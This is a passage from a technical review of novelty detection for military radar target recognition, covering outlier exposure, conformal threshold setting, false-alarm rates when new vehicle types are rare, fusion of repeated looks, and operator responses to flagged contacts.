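Suppose a classifier for tanks, carriers and trucks gives softmax values of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 for a radar image of a ship used as an outlier in training. The second term of the loss is 3.02 before weighting, whereas three equal values would give 1.10. Each training step changes a logit in proportion to the difference between its softmax value and one third, so the step lowers the logit for "tank" and raises the other two. A labelled tank with the same output has a loss of only 0.025, and the first term keeps its "tank" value high.

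The detector can use the same softmax score as before, because outlier exposure trains the network to produce nearly equal logits for inputs that resemble the outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues applied the method to classifiers they had already trained, usually training them for ten more passes through the data. They set λ to 0.5 for images, which barely affected accuracy on known classes. On unknowns that were not among the outliers, the average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for a classifier that sorted small photographs into ten classes, and from 0.649 to 0.922 for one with 200 classes. Outliers can help even when they look nothing like the unknowns in the test. For example, a classifier of house numbers became better at flagging emojis and letters after exposure to everyday photographs.

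### An Air Force study of radar images

*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), a study done at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, applied outlier exposure to radar for cases where developers have only a few labelled images of each vehicle.

In the first stage, Inkawhich pooled about 100,000 unlabelled chips (small images cut from larger radar scenes) from eight public collections. About 90% of them showed ship-like targets, and none showed the land vehicles of the MSTAR test set. A network learned features from the chips using SimCLR, a method that makes two altered versions of each chip, for example by cropping it or adding noise. Training moves the features of the two versions closer together and those of different chips further apart.

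In the second stage, Inkawhich kept this network fixed and trained a small two-layer classifier on its features, with between 1 and 25 labelled images per vehicle type. The chips from the first stage served again as outliers, so outlier exposure needed no additional data. The weight λ was again 0.5. The detector divided the logits by 100 before calculating the softmax score. With a divisor this large, the score ranks inputs almost entirely by how far the highest logit exceeds the average.

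Each run of the detection test used seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types, chosen at random, as known classes and held out the other three as unknowns. The test also used random noise, handwritten digits and simulated vehicles on three backgrounds. None of these images were among the outliers. The figures below are AUROC values for 25 labelled images per class, averaged over 250 randomised runs.

| Unknown inputs | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
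|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Simulated vehicles, "medium" background | 0.612 | 0.936 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank inputs in the wrong order. Without outlier exposure, a random handwritten digit had a higher novelty score than a random known vehicle in only 22% of pairs, so the classifier tended to be more confident about digits than about vehicles. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.778 for digits but lower it from 0.817 to 0.183 for held-out vehicles. Inkawhich called the result surprising and left its explanation to later work. The cause may be that confidence grows with distance from the boundary between known classes, as in the earlier example of bicycles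 and airplanes.

The exposure reduced accuracy only slightly. With 25 labelled images of each of the ten vehicles, the classifier identified 89.3% correctly with outlier exposure and 90.6% without it. The best network that learned from the labelled images alone reached 84.5%.

### Why held-out vehicles gained least

The average of the six AUROC values in the table rose from 0.51 to 0.93, but the value for held-out vehicles rose by only 0.02. These vehicles are the closest match to a new tank or launcher on a battlefield. The outliers were mostly ships, so training penalised confidence about ship-like features. A held-out tank shares most of its features with the known vehicles, and the loss did not penalise confidence about those. The feature extractor was also frozen, so training on outliers could not add a feature that distinguished the held-out tank from the known ones.

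Adding labelled images of known vehicles improved the detection of held-out vehicles much more than outlier exposure did. With outlier exposure, the AUROC for held-out vehicles rose from 0.560 with one labelled image per class to 0.840 with 25, while the exposure itself never added more than 0.06. For the other five sets, the number of labelled images made little difference once the classifier had learned from outliers.

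The results for simulated vehicles also call for caution. The AUROC was 0.973 on roads but 0.872 on grass, where the MSTAR vehicles stand, so the detector was probably responding partly to the ground. It may also have responded to traces of the simulation that images of a real new vehicle would not contain.

### Recognising new conditions or detecting new classes

Inkawhich also examined whether one classifier could be accurate under both familiar and new conditions while reliably detecting unknowns. The classifier was trained on images at a depression angle of 17 degrees. Its confidence was relatively high for known vehicles at 15 degrees, which made them fairly easy to separate from vehicle types held out of training. Its confidence was low for known vehicles at 30 degrees, and their scores overlapped heavily with those of the held-out types.

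A threshold strict enough to catch most held-out vehicles also flags most known vehicles at 30 degrees, and one loose enough to accept most of those known vehicles also accepts many held-out ones. Inkawhich concluded that this design could not achieve all three aims, and warned that the trade-off might be worse with fewer labelled images, because held-out vehicles are then harder to detect.

A strict threshold discards many correct labels. In a separate test at 30 degrees with four vehicle types and 25 images of each, accuracy was 81.0% with outlier exposure and 82.0% without it. The classifier still classified most vehicles correctly, but its confidence no longer distinguished them from new types.

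The conflict also arises without outlier exposure. Rainey and colleagues, whose nearest-neighbour score used no outliers, tested four networks on 114 images of known vehicles at about 30 degrees. The score flagged 82% to 96% of the images, depending on the network, and the most accurate network had the most images flagged.

Outlier exposure can also make a network less accurate at labelling known classes. Li and colleagues trained one network on ten classes of small photographs and another on the same classes plus outliers from 597 other categories. When known classes appeared under new conditions, the second network's accuracy was more than 10% lower. They attribute this to training the network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs. Inkawhich found a much smaller loss, perhaps because the exposure changed only the final classifier and not the feature extractor.

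Developers can reduce the conflict by adding labelled images from steeper angles, since the first part of the loss then rewards confidence about those views. But images of an opponent's vehicles are scarce, which is largely why outlier exposure is attractive. A system that has to follow known vehicles through changing angles may work better with less outlier exposure, or a looser threshold, than one whose main task is to notice new types.

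### Borrowed, simulated and generated outliers

*Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition* (Sisti and Bennette, 2022) compares ways of obtaining outliers and makes practical recommendations for overhead imagery and radar. It starts from the difficulty of finding features that distinguish unknown objects. These features often have to be learned, and a network can learn them from outliers. For example, if some outliers have launch tubes and the known vehicles do not, training encourages the network to represent the tubes.

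The simplest source of examples to reject is another data set. Hendrycks and colleagues found that variety matters more than size when they exposed a ten-class classifier to outliers from a growing number of categories. Detection, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (100% is perfect), improved from 78.5% with ten categories to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50. In other tests, 50,000 images drawn from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as larger samples.

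Outliers that differ from the known data in some trivial way are less useful, because the network can learn that difference and ignore everything else. This could happen in radar if all the outliers came from a different sensor with its own noise pattern. In experiments with text, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection by making the outliers look more like the known data. But concentrating on the most difficult outliers slightly worsened detection of noise in their tests, while improving detection of the hardest unknowns.

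As outliers, civilian vehicles would resemble military targets more closely than ships do. The *ATRNet-STAR* collection, which became available after Inkawhich's study, includes 40 civilian types and could provide these outliers. However, a classifier might then learn the differences between the two collections instead of the differences between the vehicles.

Developers can also make outliers artificially. Adding noise to known images is easy, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that the classifier quickly memorised the noise and detected other unknowns no better than before. They also tested a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Its images raised the AUROC of a ten-class classifier only from 0.881 to 0.896, while further training with varied real photographs raised it to 0.972.

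Newer generators do better. *RODEO* (2025) compares noise, ImageNet photographs and outliers that a generator adapts to the known data. The figures below are detection scores out of 100.

| Known images | Noise | Borrowed photographs | Adapted outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 64.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 60.1 | 90.0 | 99.4 |
| Head CT scans | 59.0 | 61.8 | 87.3 |
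| Brain MRI scans | 45.3 | 69.3 | 76.3 |
| Industrial products | 41.9 | 64.6 | 61.5 |

Adapted outliers made no difference for everyday photographs but helped a great deal for CT scans, which look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet. Radar images are just as unlike photographs, so they might benefit too, although the results for industrial products show that adaptation does not always help. Generated examples are also used with data other than images. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), for instance, trains a generative adversarial network as part of a system that identifies drones by their radio signals.

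Another approach alters borrowed outliers to make them harder training examples. In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) changed each outlier slightly to mislead the classifier (an adversarial perturbation), then trained the classifier to have low confidence in the result. They tested this on SAMPLE, a set of matching real and simulated radar images of MSTAR vehicles. The method nearly doubled detection performance in some settings and did particularly well when all the labelled training images were simulated.

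Simulation could also produce outliers that resemble a weapon that analysts expect but have never imaged. A developer could build a computer model of a new launcher and calculate its radar echoes from many angles. However, the classifier may again learn to recognize simulated images instead of unfamiliar weapons. In driving research, developers cut objects out of other photographs and paste them into street scenes, which keeps the background the same. This would be harder with radar images, where a vehicle also casts a shadow and reflects waves off the ground beside it. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that little research has examined how the choice of outliers affects detection, even for ordinary photographs.

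Some applications cannot supply a large and varied set of outliers. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of industrial machines, for which recordings of normal operation are plentiful but recordings of defects are rare. It argues that a detector should adapt to however many outliers are available. Recordings of hostile jamming pose much the same difficulty.

The outliers used in training, whatever their source, must differ from the unknowns in the test, or the result will be too favourable. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) enforces this by dividing the unknown data into two groups and drawing training outliers only from the group that is not in the test. In the original method, Hendrycks and colleagues also required separate sets and removed images that appeared in both, although the 2026 paper describes that method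 as permitting some overlap.

### Newer training targets

Since 2025, researchers have questioned whether equal values are the right target for every outlier. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, give the example of a school bus as an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks. The bus is more like a truck than like a cat, but equal targets train the network to ignore this similarity. They argue that erasing such similarities makes known and unknown inputs harder to separate.

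The method calculates a separate target for each outlier by dividing the network's logits by a number T and applying softmax. Suppose the network gives a launcher logits of 4, 1 and 0 for tank, carrier and truck. The ordinary softmax values are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With T = 4, the target becomes 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, which is much less confident, although tank is still the highest. Training adjusts T between 1 and 10 to make the target values more equal, while also moving the network's output towards the targets.

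Wan and colleagues compared the softmax score of an ordinary classifier with the results of outlier exposure and of their own method. These are FPR95 values, so lower is better:

| Known classes | Unknowns | No outliers | Outlier exposure | Adaptive targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
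| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | Near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

Adaptive targets improved every result, but usually by less than three percentage points. The benefit of outlier exposure itself varied far more. It was large for near unknowns in the two CIFAR tests, unlike in Inkawhich's study. The outliers in those CIFAR tests came from the same image collection as some of the near unknowns, though from different categories, so a shared style may explain part of the gain. With ImageNet-200, exposure made almost no difference to far unknowns. T2FNorm, a training method that uses no outliers, accepted only 25.3% of them.

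*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses outliers to shape the features instead of the softmax values. The method learns one set of directions in feature space that captures how known inputs vary and another that captures how outliers vary. It reconstructs a new input's features from each set, then subtracts the outlier error from the known error to get the score. If a launcher's error is 5 with the known directions and 2 with the outlier directions, its score of 3 marks it as novel. A tank with errors of 1 and 4 scores −3 and is treated as known. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score compares the input with both known inputs and outliers, but it detects the launcher only if the launcher resembles the outliers more than the known vehicles.

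Another option is to give the classifier an extra output for unknowns and train that output on the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found this less effective than equal targets. In tests by Wan and colleagues, a recent version was slightly better than outlier exposure on ImageNet-200 and slightly worse on near unknowns for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues showed how much such an output depends on its training examples. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of unknowns. The extra output worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

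## Thresholds, false alarms and what follows a flag

Developers must choose a threshold to turn a novelty score into a decision. A low threshold catches more unknowns but causes more false alarms, which are flags on known inputs. AUROC avoids the choice because it summarises performance over all thresholds. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that any practical system must use one threshold, and leaves open how to find a good one without knowing the distribution of the unknowns.

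### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold using only known inputs. They calculate a novelty score for each input, sort the scores and take a high percentile as the threshold. To accept 95% of 1,000 known images, for example, they use the 950th score in ascending order. The 95% figure is a convention. *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (2018) gives the example of the 99th percentile, which amounts to assuming that 1% of the training data is noise.

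That study took its percentile from the training images. If the network has fitted those images closely, new images of the same vehicles will tend to score higher and cause more false alarms than planned. Using a calibration set, made up of known images not used in training, avoids this problem.

A single threshold can affect known classes very differently. *Pseudo-Zernike Based Multi-Pass Automatic Target Recognition From Multi-Channel SAR* (2014) tested a radar recogniser that combines images from three sensors and can answer "unknown". With one threshold for all targets, the recogniser answered "unknown" in 9% of trials for one known target and in none for another. It mistook the second target for a different one in 22% of trials, so that target was not especially easy to recognise.

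*Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) calculates the percentile separately for each class, because the features of some classes are more spread out than those of others. In the 2018 study, however, a single threshold was consistently more accurate. The better choice may depend on the number of images. With 25 calibration images of a tank, the 95th percentile depends on the two or three highest scores, so one odd image can shift it considerably.

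### Conformal methods

Conformal methods add a guarantee to the percentile rule. For each new input, the detector compares its novelty score with the n scores in the calibration set and calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector flags an input if p is no greater than α, the false-alarm rate developers will tolerate. With 99 calibration images and an α of 0.05, it flags an input if at most four calibration scores are at least as high as the input's, since (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05.

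If the new input is a known vehicle from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top five is therefore 5%, or less if scores can tie. This holds for any novelty score, whatever the shape of the distribution. A 5% rate requires at least 19 calibration images, because the smallest possible p-value with n images is 1/(n + 1).

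The guarantee covers only false alarms. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes, the method still needs a good score to flag outliers effectively. A random score would also give 5% false alarms, but it would catch only 5% of unknowns.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain that the true rate for any one set varies around this average according to a beta distribution. With 99 images, the standard deviation is about two percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in ten would lead to a false-alarm rate above 8%. With 9,999 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points. Novello and colleagues checked this on 53 sets of 10,000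 photographs of house numbers, and the rates varied almost exactly as the distribution predicts. In a control experiment, *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) aimed for an error rate of 4% and got 4.4% with its calibration set.

Developers normally have only one calibration set, so they may want a guarantee on the false-alarm rate for that set. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) provides one that holds with high probability, but it requires a stricter threshold. With 99 calibration images, flagging only inputs with a p-value of 0.02 or less would keep the true false-alarm rate below 5% for about 96% of calibration sets. The average rate would fall to 2%, but the detector would catch fewer unknowns.

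Novello and colleagues applied a similar correction to published test results. To be 99% sure of not underestimating false alarms, they had to lower most AUROC values by one or two percentage points. That is a small reduction to accept for a safety-critical system, but it is large enough to erase many of the claimed improvements of one score over another.

### When the guarantee fails

Conformal guarantees assume that calibration inputs and future known inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could appear is equally likely. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of email filtering, states that if the distributions of these two sets of inputs differ by a total variation distance of ε, the limit on false alarms rises from α to α + ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two distributions. With an ε of 0.3, a limit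 of 5% becomes 35%.

New viewing angles can cause a shift of this kind or worse. In the radar tests by Rainey and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour score flagged most images of known vehicles seen from about 30 degrees. A conformal threshold set using images taken at 15 or 17 degrees would give no useful protection against such a change.

Developers can watch for a shift by tracking the p-values. For known inputs these should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an excess of small values is a warning. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this idea but cautions that the signal fades, because each new observation joins the data that later ones are ranked against. *ConformalGuard* notes that monitoring can detect a warning sign but does not restore the guarantee. On a battlefield, an excess of small p-values could mean either that the weather has changed or that many new vehicles have arrived.

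Successive images of one moving vehicle violate exchangeability too, because each resembles the one before. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses the same problem in robot control by calibrating on whole trajectories instead of single steps. A vehicle tracker could do the same by keeping only the highest score from each calibration track. The 5% false-alarm rate would then apply to each track, so a vehicle in view for 200 images would not have 200 chances of a false alarm.

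Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average false-alarm rate across all known inputs. Suppose 90% of contacts are trucks, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 10% are tanks, with a rate of 41%. The overall rate is 5%, but the system wrongly flags about two in five tanks as unknown. To address this, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes Mondrian calibration, which calculates p-values separately within groups. A system could group its inputs by depression angle, for example, if it had enough calibration images at each angle.

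### Why most flags can be false

A well-calibrated detector can still produce mostly false alarms, because new types are rare. Suppose a system records 10,000 contacts, of which 50 are vehicles of a new type, and the threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. The other 5% of the 9,950 known contacts cause about 498 false alarms. If the detector misses 30% of the new vehicles, it catches 35, and about one flag in 15 is correct. If it misses 90%, it catches 5, and about one flag in 100 is correct.

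| Known contacts | New contacts | Known accepted | Unknowns missed | Unknowns caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,950 | 50 | 95% | 30% | 35 | 498 | 1 in 15 |
| 9,950 | 50 | 95% | 64% | 18 | 498 | 1 in 29 |
| 9,950 | 50 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 498 | 1 in 100 |
| 9,950 | 50 | 99% | 60% | 20 | 100 | 1 in 6 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 95% | 30% | 3,500 | 250 | 14 in 15 |

The 64% miss rate comes from the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues on difficult photographs. The fourth row shows a hypothetical stricter threshold that raises the miss rate from 30% to 60%. A larger share of the flags is then correct, but the detector finds 15 fewer new vehicles.

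The last row shows why laboratory results can mislead. Novello and colleagues describe the standard test as using equal numbers of known and unknown inputs. With that mix, 14 flags in 15 are right, but for the same detector this falls to 1 in 15 when only one contact in 200 is new. AUROC and FPR95 are identical in both cases because neither depends on how common the unknowns are.

Missed unknowns also affect how reliable the labels on accepted contacts are. Without a detector, one label in 200 would belong to a vehicle of the new type. A detector that misses 30% of unknowns reduces this to about one in 630 accepted contacts. One that misses 90% reduces it only to one in 211, so operators would have checked some 500 flags to make the remaining labels almost no more reliable.

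### Pooling several looks

A system that observes the same object several times can combine the results. Koch (2013), in *One Class Multiple Look Fusion*, writes that more views allow decisions with fewer misses and false alarms, and compares three ways of combining the views, including Bayesian fusion.

In the example above, the initial odds that a contact is new are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. If the detector catches 70% of unknowns and flags 5% of known inputs, a flag is 14 times as likely for an unknown as for a known input, so each flag multiplies the odds by 14. If the detector catches 10% of unknowns and also flags 5% of known inputs, the factor is 2. The table gives the chance that a contact is new if every look produces a flag and the looks are independent.

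| Flags in a row | Detector misses 30% | Detector misses 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 93% | 3.9% |

Three flags from the better detector are strong evidence of a new vehicle, while it would take eight from the weaker one to reach even odds. But an operator who waited for three flags in three looks would find only 34% of the new vehicles, even with the better detector, because 0.7³ is 0.34.

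The sequential probability ratio test, another of the methods that Koch compares, does not fix the number of looks in advance. After each look, it multiplies a running total by how much more likely the result is for an unknown object than for a known one. A flag multiplies the total by 14, and a look without a flag multiplies it by 0.30/0.95, or 0.32. The test continues until the total passes an upper or lower limit. It can settle clear cases quickly, but it requires an estimate of how often the detector catches unknowns, which developers have to guess for a weapon they have never seen.

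All these gains shrink when the looks are not independent. A known tank with a tarpaulin over its turret may look unfamiliar in every image, and a new launcher may always look familiar if the network ignores the tubes that distinguish it. More images of the same view repeat the error. If the scores of any two looks have correlation ρ, averaging n looks reduces random variation only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent looks would. With a correlation of 0.8, ten looks are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more looks cannot raise that figure above 1.25.

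*Azimuth Correlation Models for Radar Imaging*, by DeVore, O'Sullivan and Montagnino, notes that many applications treat data from different directions as independent, although this is not always valid. *Bayesian Decision-Level Fusion Algorithm for Addressing Correlated Inputs* (2025) notes that successive ATR labels for one object may be correlated even if the classifier processes each look separately.

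One solution is to discard looks that are too similar. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) tracks road users with a laser scanner and counts a new scan as a separate observation only if it differs enough from earlier ones. Using every scan would make the classifier overconfident, according to the paper. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) keeps all the looks but models each as a mixture of an independent observation and one that depends on earlier observations. In both cases, moving the sensor to a new angle is more useful than waiting for another image from the same place.

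*Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (2022) uses a simpler rule and keeps only unknown objects that the system can track over several video frames. This removes brief false alarms caused by noise. It would not remove the tank under the tarpaulin, and it delays every genuine alarm.

### Responding to a flag

Heim (2022), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, illustrates two responses to low confidence with a robot that looks for friendly trucks. If its confidence is at least 0.5, the robot marks a friendly truck on the map. Otherwise, it can mark an "unknown vehicle" or move to get a better view. Heim gives no measurements of how well either response works. Both also depend on the classifier's own confidence, so a new rocket launcher classified as a friendly truck with a confidence of 0.98 would trigger neither.

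Withholding a flagged object's label takes no time, but operators lose information that may well be correct, as it was for most of the flagged vehicles in one test by Rainey and colleagues. A system could instead show the label with a warning, though operators under pressure might read the label and overlook the warning.

**Asking an operator** takes the most human time. If the 533 flags in the first row of the table arrive evenly over four hours, that is 133 an hour. An operator who needs 30 seconds for each can check 120 an hour. After four hours, 53 flags are waiting, and a new one waits almost 27 minutes. Even the 30-second check may be too slow, since a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time.

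The operator also needs evidence to judge a flag. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*, an article about US Army research, reports that it is no longer always clear why a system considers an object a tank, or how confident it is. A novelty score alone is less useful to the operator than the image itself, the known vehicles that most resemble the object, and a note of whether the viewing angle is unusual.

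Operators who find that 14 of every 15 flags are false have good reason to give the next one less attention, and an opponent could make this worse by provoking false alarms. Neither Heim nor the studies of scores and thresholds measured operators' workload or trust in alarms, so the concern rests on the calculated share of false flags, and it is uncertain how quickly trust would decline. A convincing trial would need a realistic share of new vehicles, because operators who saw as many unknown vehicles as known ones would learn to trust the flags far more than they should.

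**Cueing a second sensor** can resolve a flag without an operator. For example, a radar might direct a camera to the contact. The camera needs time to turn and focus, cannot look at two contacts at once and may see nothing through cloud or smoke. A second sensor is most useful when its errors have different causes from the first sensor's. *The effects of correlation on the performance of ATR systems* (2009) notes that calculations for combined systems often assume that the sensors and classifiers are independent, although they may be correlated. Two classifiers trained on the same list of vehicles could both mistake a new launcher for a tank.

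After a flag, a system can keep part of the information by **falling back to a coarser class**. If a classifier gives "tank" 0.50, "carrier" 0.45 and "truck" 0.05, it can add the first two scores and report a tracked vehicle at 0.95. This takes almost no time, but "tracked vehicle" may also cover a bulldozer, so the answer may be too imprecise for a decision about force. The combined value is also still a softmax score, which can be high for an unfamiliar object, so a wheeled launcher that resembled a tank would be called tracked with high confidence.

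Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, provided the object belongs to a known class. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), a photograph of a traffic accident whose lighting resembled a fire received both labels. The study describes such sets as particularly valuable for experts who examine the image further. A set containing "tank" and "carrier" would justify the answer "tracked vehicle", and an empty set would be a reason to answer "unknown".

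**Holding fire** prevents an irreversible mistake while the system or the operator gathers evidence. The risk of waiting depends on the contact. A parked vehicle will probably still be there in a minute, but a missile moving at 300 metres per second travels 3 kilometres in ten seconds. A defensive system that always held fire on unfamiliar contacts would be weakest against new weapons, but always firing on them would treat unfamiliarity as evidence of hostile intent, when the object might be an ambulance. The novelty score cannot determine whether to fire because it contains no information about intent.

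### Sorting relevant from irrelevant unknowns

Many unknown objects are of no military interest. *Relevance Detection of Unknown Classes through Cluster Distances* (Sitaldin, 2022) addresses this problem. The master's thesis, carried out at Delft University of Technology with the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a surveillance drone that recognises cars and trucks but also encounters vans, birds and a lost screwdriver. A detector that correctly flagged every unfamiliar object would still burden analysts with harmless ones.

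Sitaldin's method lets users define relevance by choosing example classes, such as road vehicles. A vision-language model called CLIP turns each image into 512 features, and a second step compresses these to three or ten. The method groups the test images into clusters and measures the average distance from each cluster to the clusters of the example classes. The relevance score is one divided by this distance, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A new kind of vehicle should be closer than a bird to the known vehicles, and so score higher.

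The test used everyday photographs in 345 categories, of which Sitaldin counted 11, all road vehicles, as relevant. The method learned from one to ten of these 11 and had to separate road vehicles from everything else. Its AUROC ranged from 0.99 to 1.00. Straight-line distance between cluster centres performed better than measures that account for each cluster's shape. Learning from a single road vehicle category was enough.

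The results were weaker near the boundary between relevant and irrelevant objects. Straight-line distance correctly treated motorbikes as irrelevant only about 30% of the time. The method also wrongly classified some photographs of churches as relevant, and these showed police cars or other emergency vehicles in front of the churches. Sitaldin had forgotten to list vans as road vehicles, but the method still classified almost all of them as relevant.

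These near-perfect scores do not show that the complete system would work. Sitaldin removed the OOD detector from the tests because its high rate of false alarms would have obscured the relevance results. The method also compares clusters of images, but the first launcher of a new type may appear only once. The photographs also have little in common with radar images.

Relevance sorting would not remove the 498 false alarms in the earlier example either, because they are known military vehicles and would score as highly relevant. The method could discard birds and farm buildings, but operators would still have the harder task of distinguishing a new tank from a known one at an odd angle. Because the method judges relevance by appearance, it might also rate an ordinary civilian lorry with a weapon inside as irrelevant.

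### From flagged inputs to a retrained model

A flag can also be the first step towards recognising a new type. The system stores the sensor data, and analysts work out what the object is, perhaps using photographs or intelligence reports. Developers then add a label and retrain the classifier. For some signals, such as jamming, software can group flagged examples into candidate classes before an analyst sees them.

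The detector can improve even when analysts don't identify every object. *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (2023) describes a method that needs only weak human feedback, without class names or boxes drawn around objects. The feedback arrives in separate sessions, and a small module on top of the original network learns from it after each one. The original network does not change, so it recognises known objects as before. The module can learn to flag launchers more reliably, but naming them still requires a new class.

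A classifier can forget old classes when a new one is added, so the new training data should also include images of the old types. The classifier does not need many images of the new type. Inkawhich's radar classifier did well with 25 labelled images per type, and the detector in the example would collect 35 if it missed 30% of the unknowns.

Those 35 images would be a biased sample, however, because they show the launchers that looked least like known vehicles. The system labelled the 15 that most resembled tanks as "tank", so they never reached an analyst. If developers later trained a new classifier on the system's own labels, it would learn to label these launchers as tanks. Checking a random sample of accepted contacts would help only a little, because 15 of about 9,470 are launchers and a sample of 500 would contain fewer than one on average. Once analysts have identified the new type,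 searching the stored data for similar images is more efficient.

Retraining the network also invalidates the old threshold, because its scores change. *ConformalGuard* recommends freezing the updated model, collecting a fresh calibration set of known inputs and recalculating all the ranks before deployment. The set must not contain unknown vehicles that the system has accepted as known, because their high scores would raise the threshold and make the next unknown vehicle harder to detect.

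## New vehicle types in radar and infrared images

A detector can flag a new vehicle only if the vehicle gets a higher novelty score than most known ones. Radar makes this difficult because images of known vehicles vary so much that a new type can fall well within their range. Tests on military vehicles show that a detector may work for one group of new types and fail for another, while its results on known vehicles stay the same.

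### Why new types are hard to spot in radar

Each pixel of a SAR image combines echoes from many small reflectors, such as stones or blades of grass. These echoes partly reinforce and partly cancel one another, which produces a grainy pattern called speckle. On uniform ground, speckle makes the power of individual pixels vary by about as much as the average power. Two images of the same tank can therefore differ in thousands of pixels, which spreads out the novelty scores of known vehicles. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) names two further difficulties: clutter (echoes from the surroundings) and the similarity between the echoes of different vehicles.

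A new vehicle type can closely resemble a known one. The BTR-60 and BTR-70, two Soviet troop carriers in the MSTAR collection, both have eight wheels and are nearly the same length and width. MSTAR images have a resolution of 0.3 metres, so a vehicle 7.5 metres long and 2.8 metres wide covers about 25 by 9 resolution cells. A hatch or missile tube that distinguishes a new type may fill only one or two of these cells.

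The viewing angle can change an image more than the vehicle type does. In one test on the ATRNet-STAR collection, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on azimuths from 0 to 60 degrees and tested them on the remaining angles. ConvNeXt, one of the best classifiers, identified 36.6% of vehicles correctly between 300 and 360 degrees but only 10.6% between 240 and 300 degrees. Accuracy was probably higher between 300 and 360 degrees because a vehicle's left and right sides look much alike, so these views mirror the training views. A detector trained only on front views of a known vehicle could easily mistake its rear for a new type.

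In some *ATRNet-STAR* scenes, buildings cast radar shadows over a vehicle or the echoes of nearby trees overlap with its own, which makes a known vehicle look unfamiliar. A familiar background can also make a new vehicle look known. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports 63.3% accuracy on ATRNet-STAR after removing the vehicle from every image, compared with about 2.5% for guessing among 40 types. The radar recorded each scene in several polarisations, so if the test images came from a random split, the same patch of ground may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

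Removing the background raised accuracy by eight percentage points when the training and test scenes differed. A classifier that relies on the background produces features that partly describe the ground. It could therefore give a low novelty score to a new launcher on familiar grass and a high one to a known truck in an unfamiliar wood.

### Five known vehicles and five unknown ones

Lee and Kim trained a convolutional network on five of the ten vehicle types in the MSTAR radar dataset and treated the other five as unknown. The known types were the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BRDM-2 scout car and two BTR armored personnel carriers. The unknown types were the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the D7 bulldozer, the ZIL-131 truck and the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun. Training images were taken at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and test images at 17 degrees, a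 small difference. Lee and Kim then swapped the two groups and trained a new network.

With a quarter of the training data, the swap lowered the AUROC from 0.910 to 0.449 for the Mahalanobis distance, from 0.878 to 0.631 for the nearest-neighbour score and from 0.742 to 0.615 for OpenMax. The network had 448 training images before the swap and 473 after it, so the amount of data does not explain the fall. The highest softmax value also separated the two groups much less clearly after the swap.

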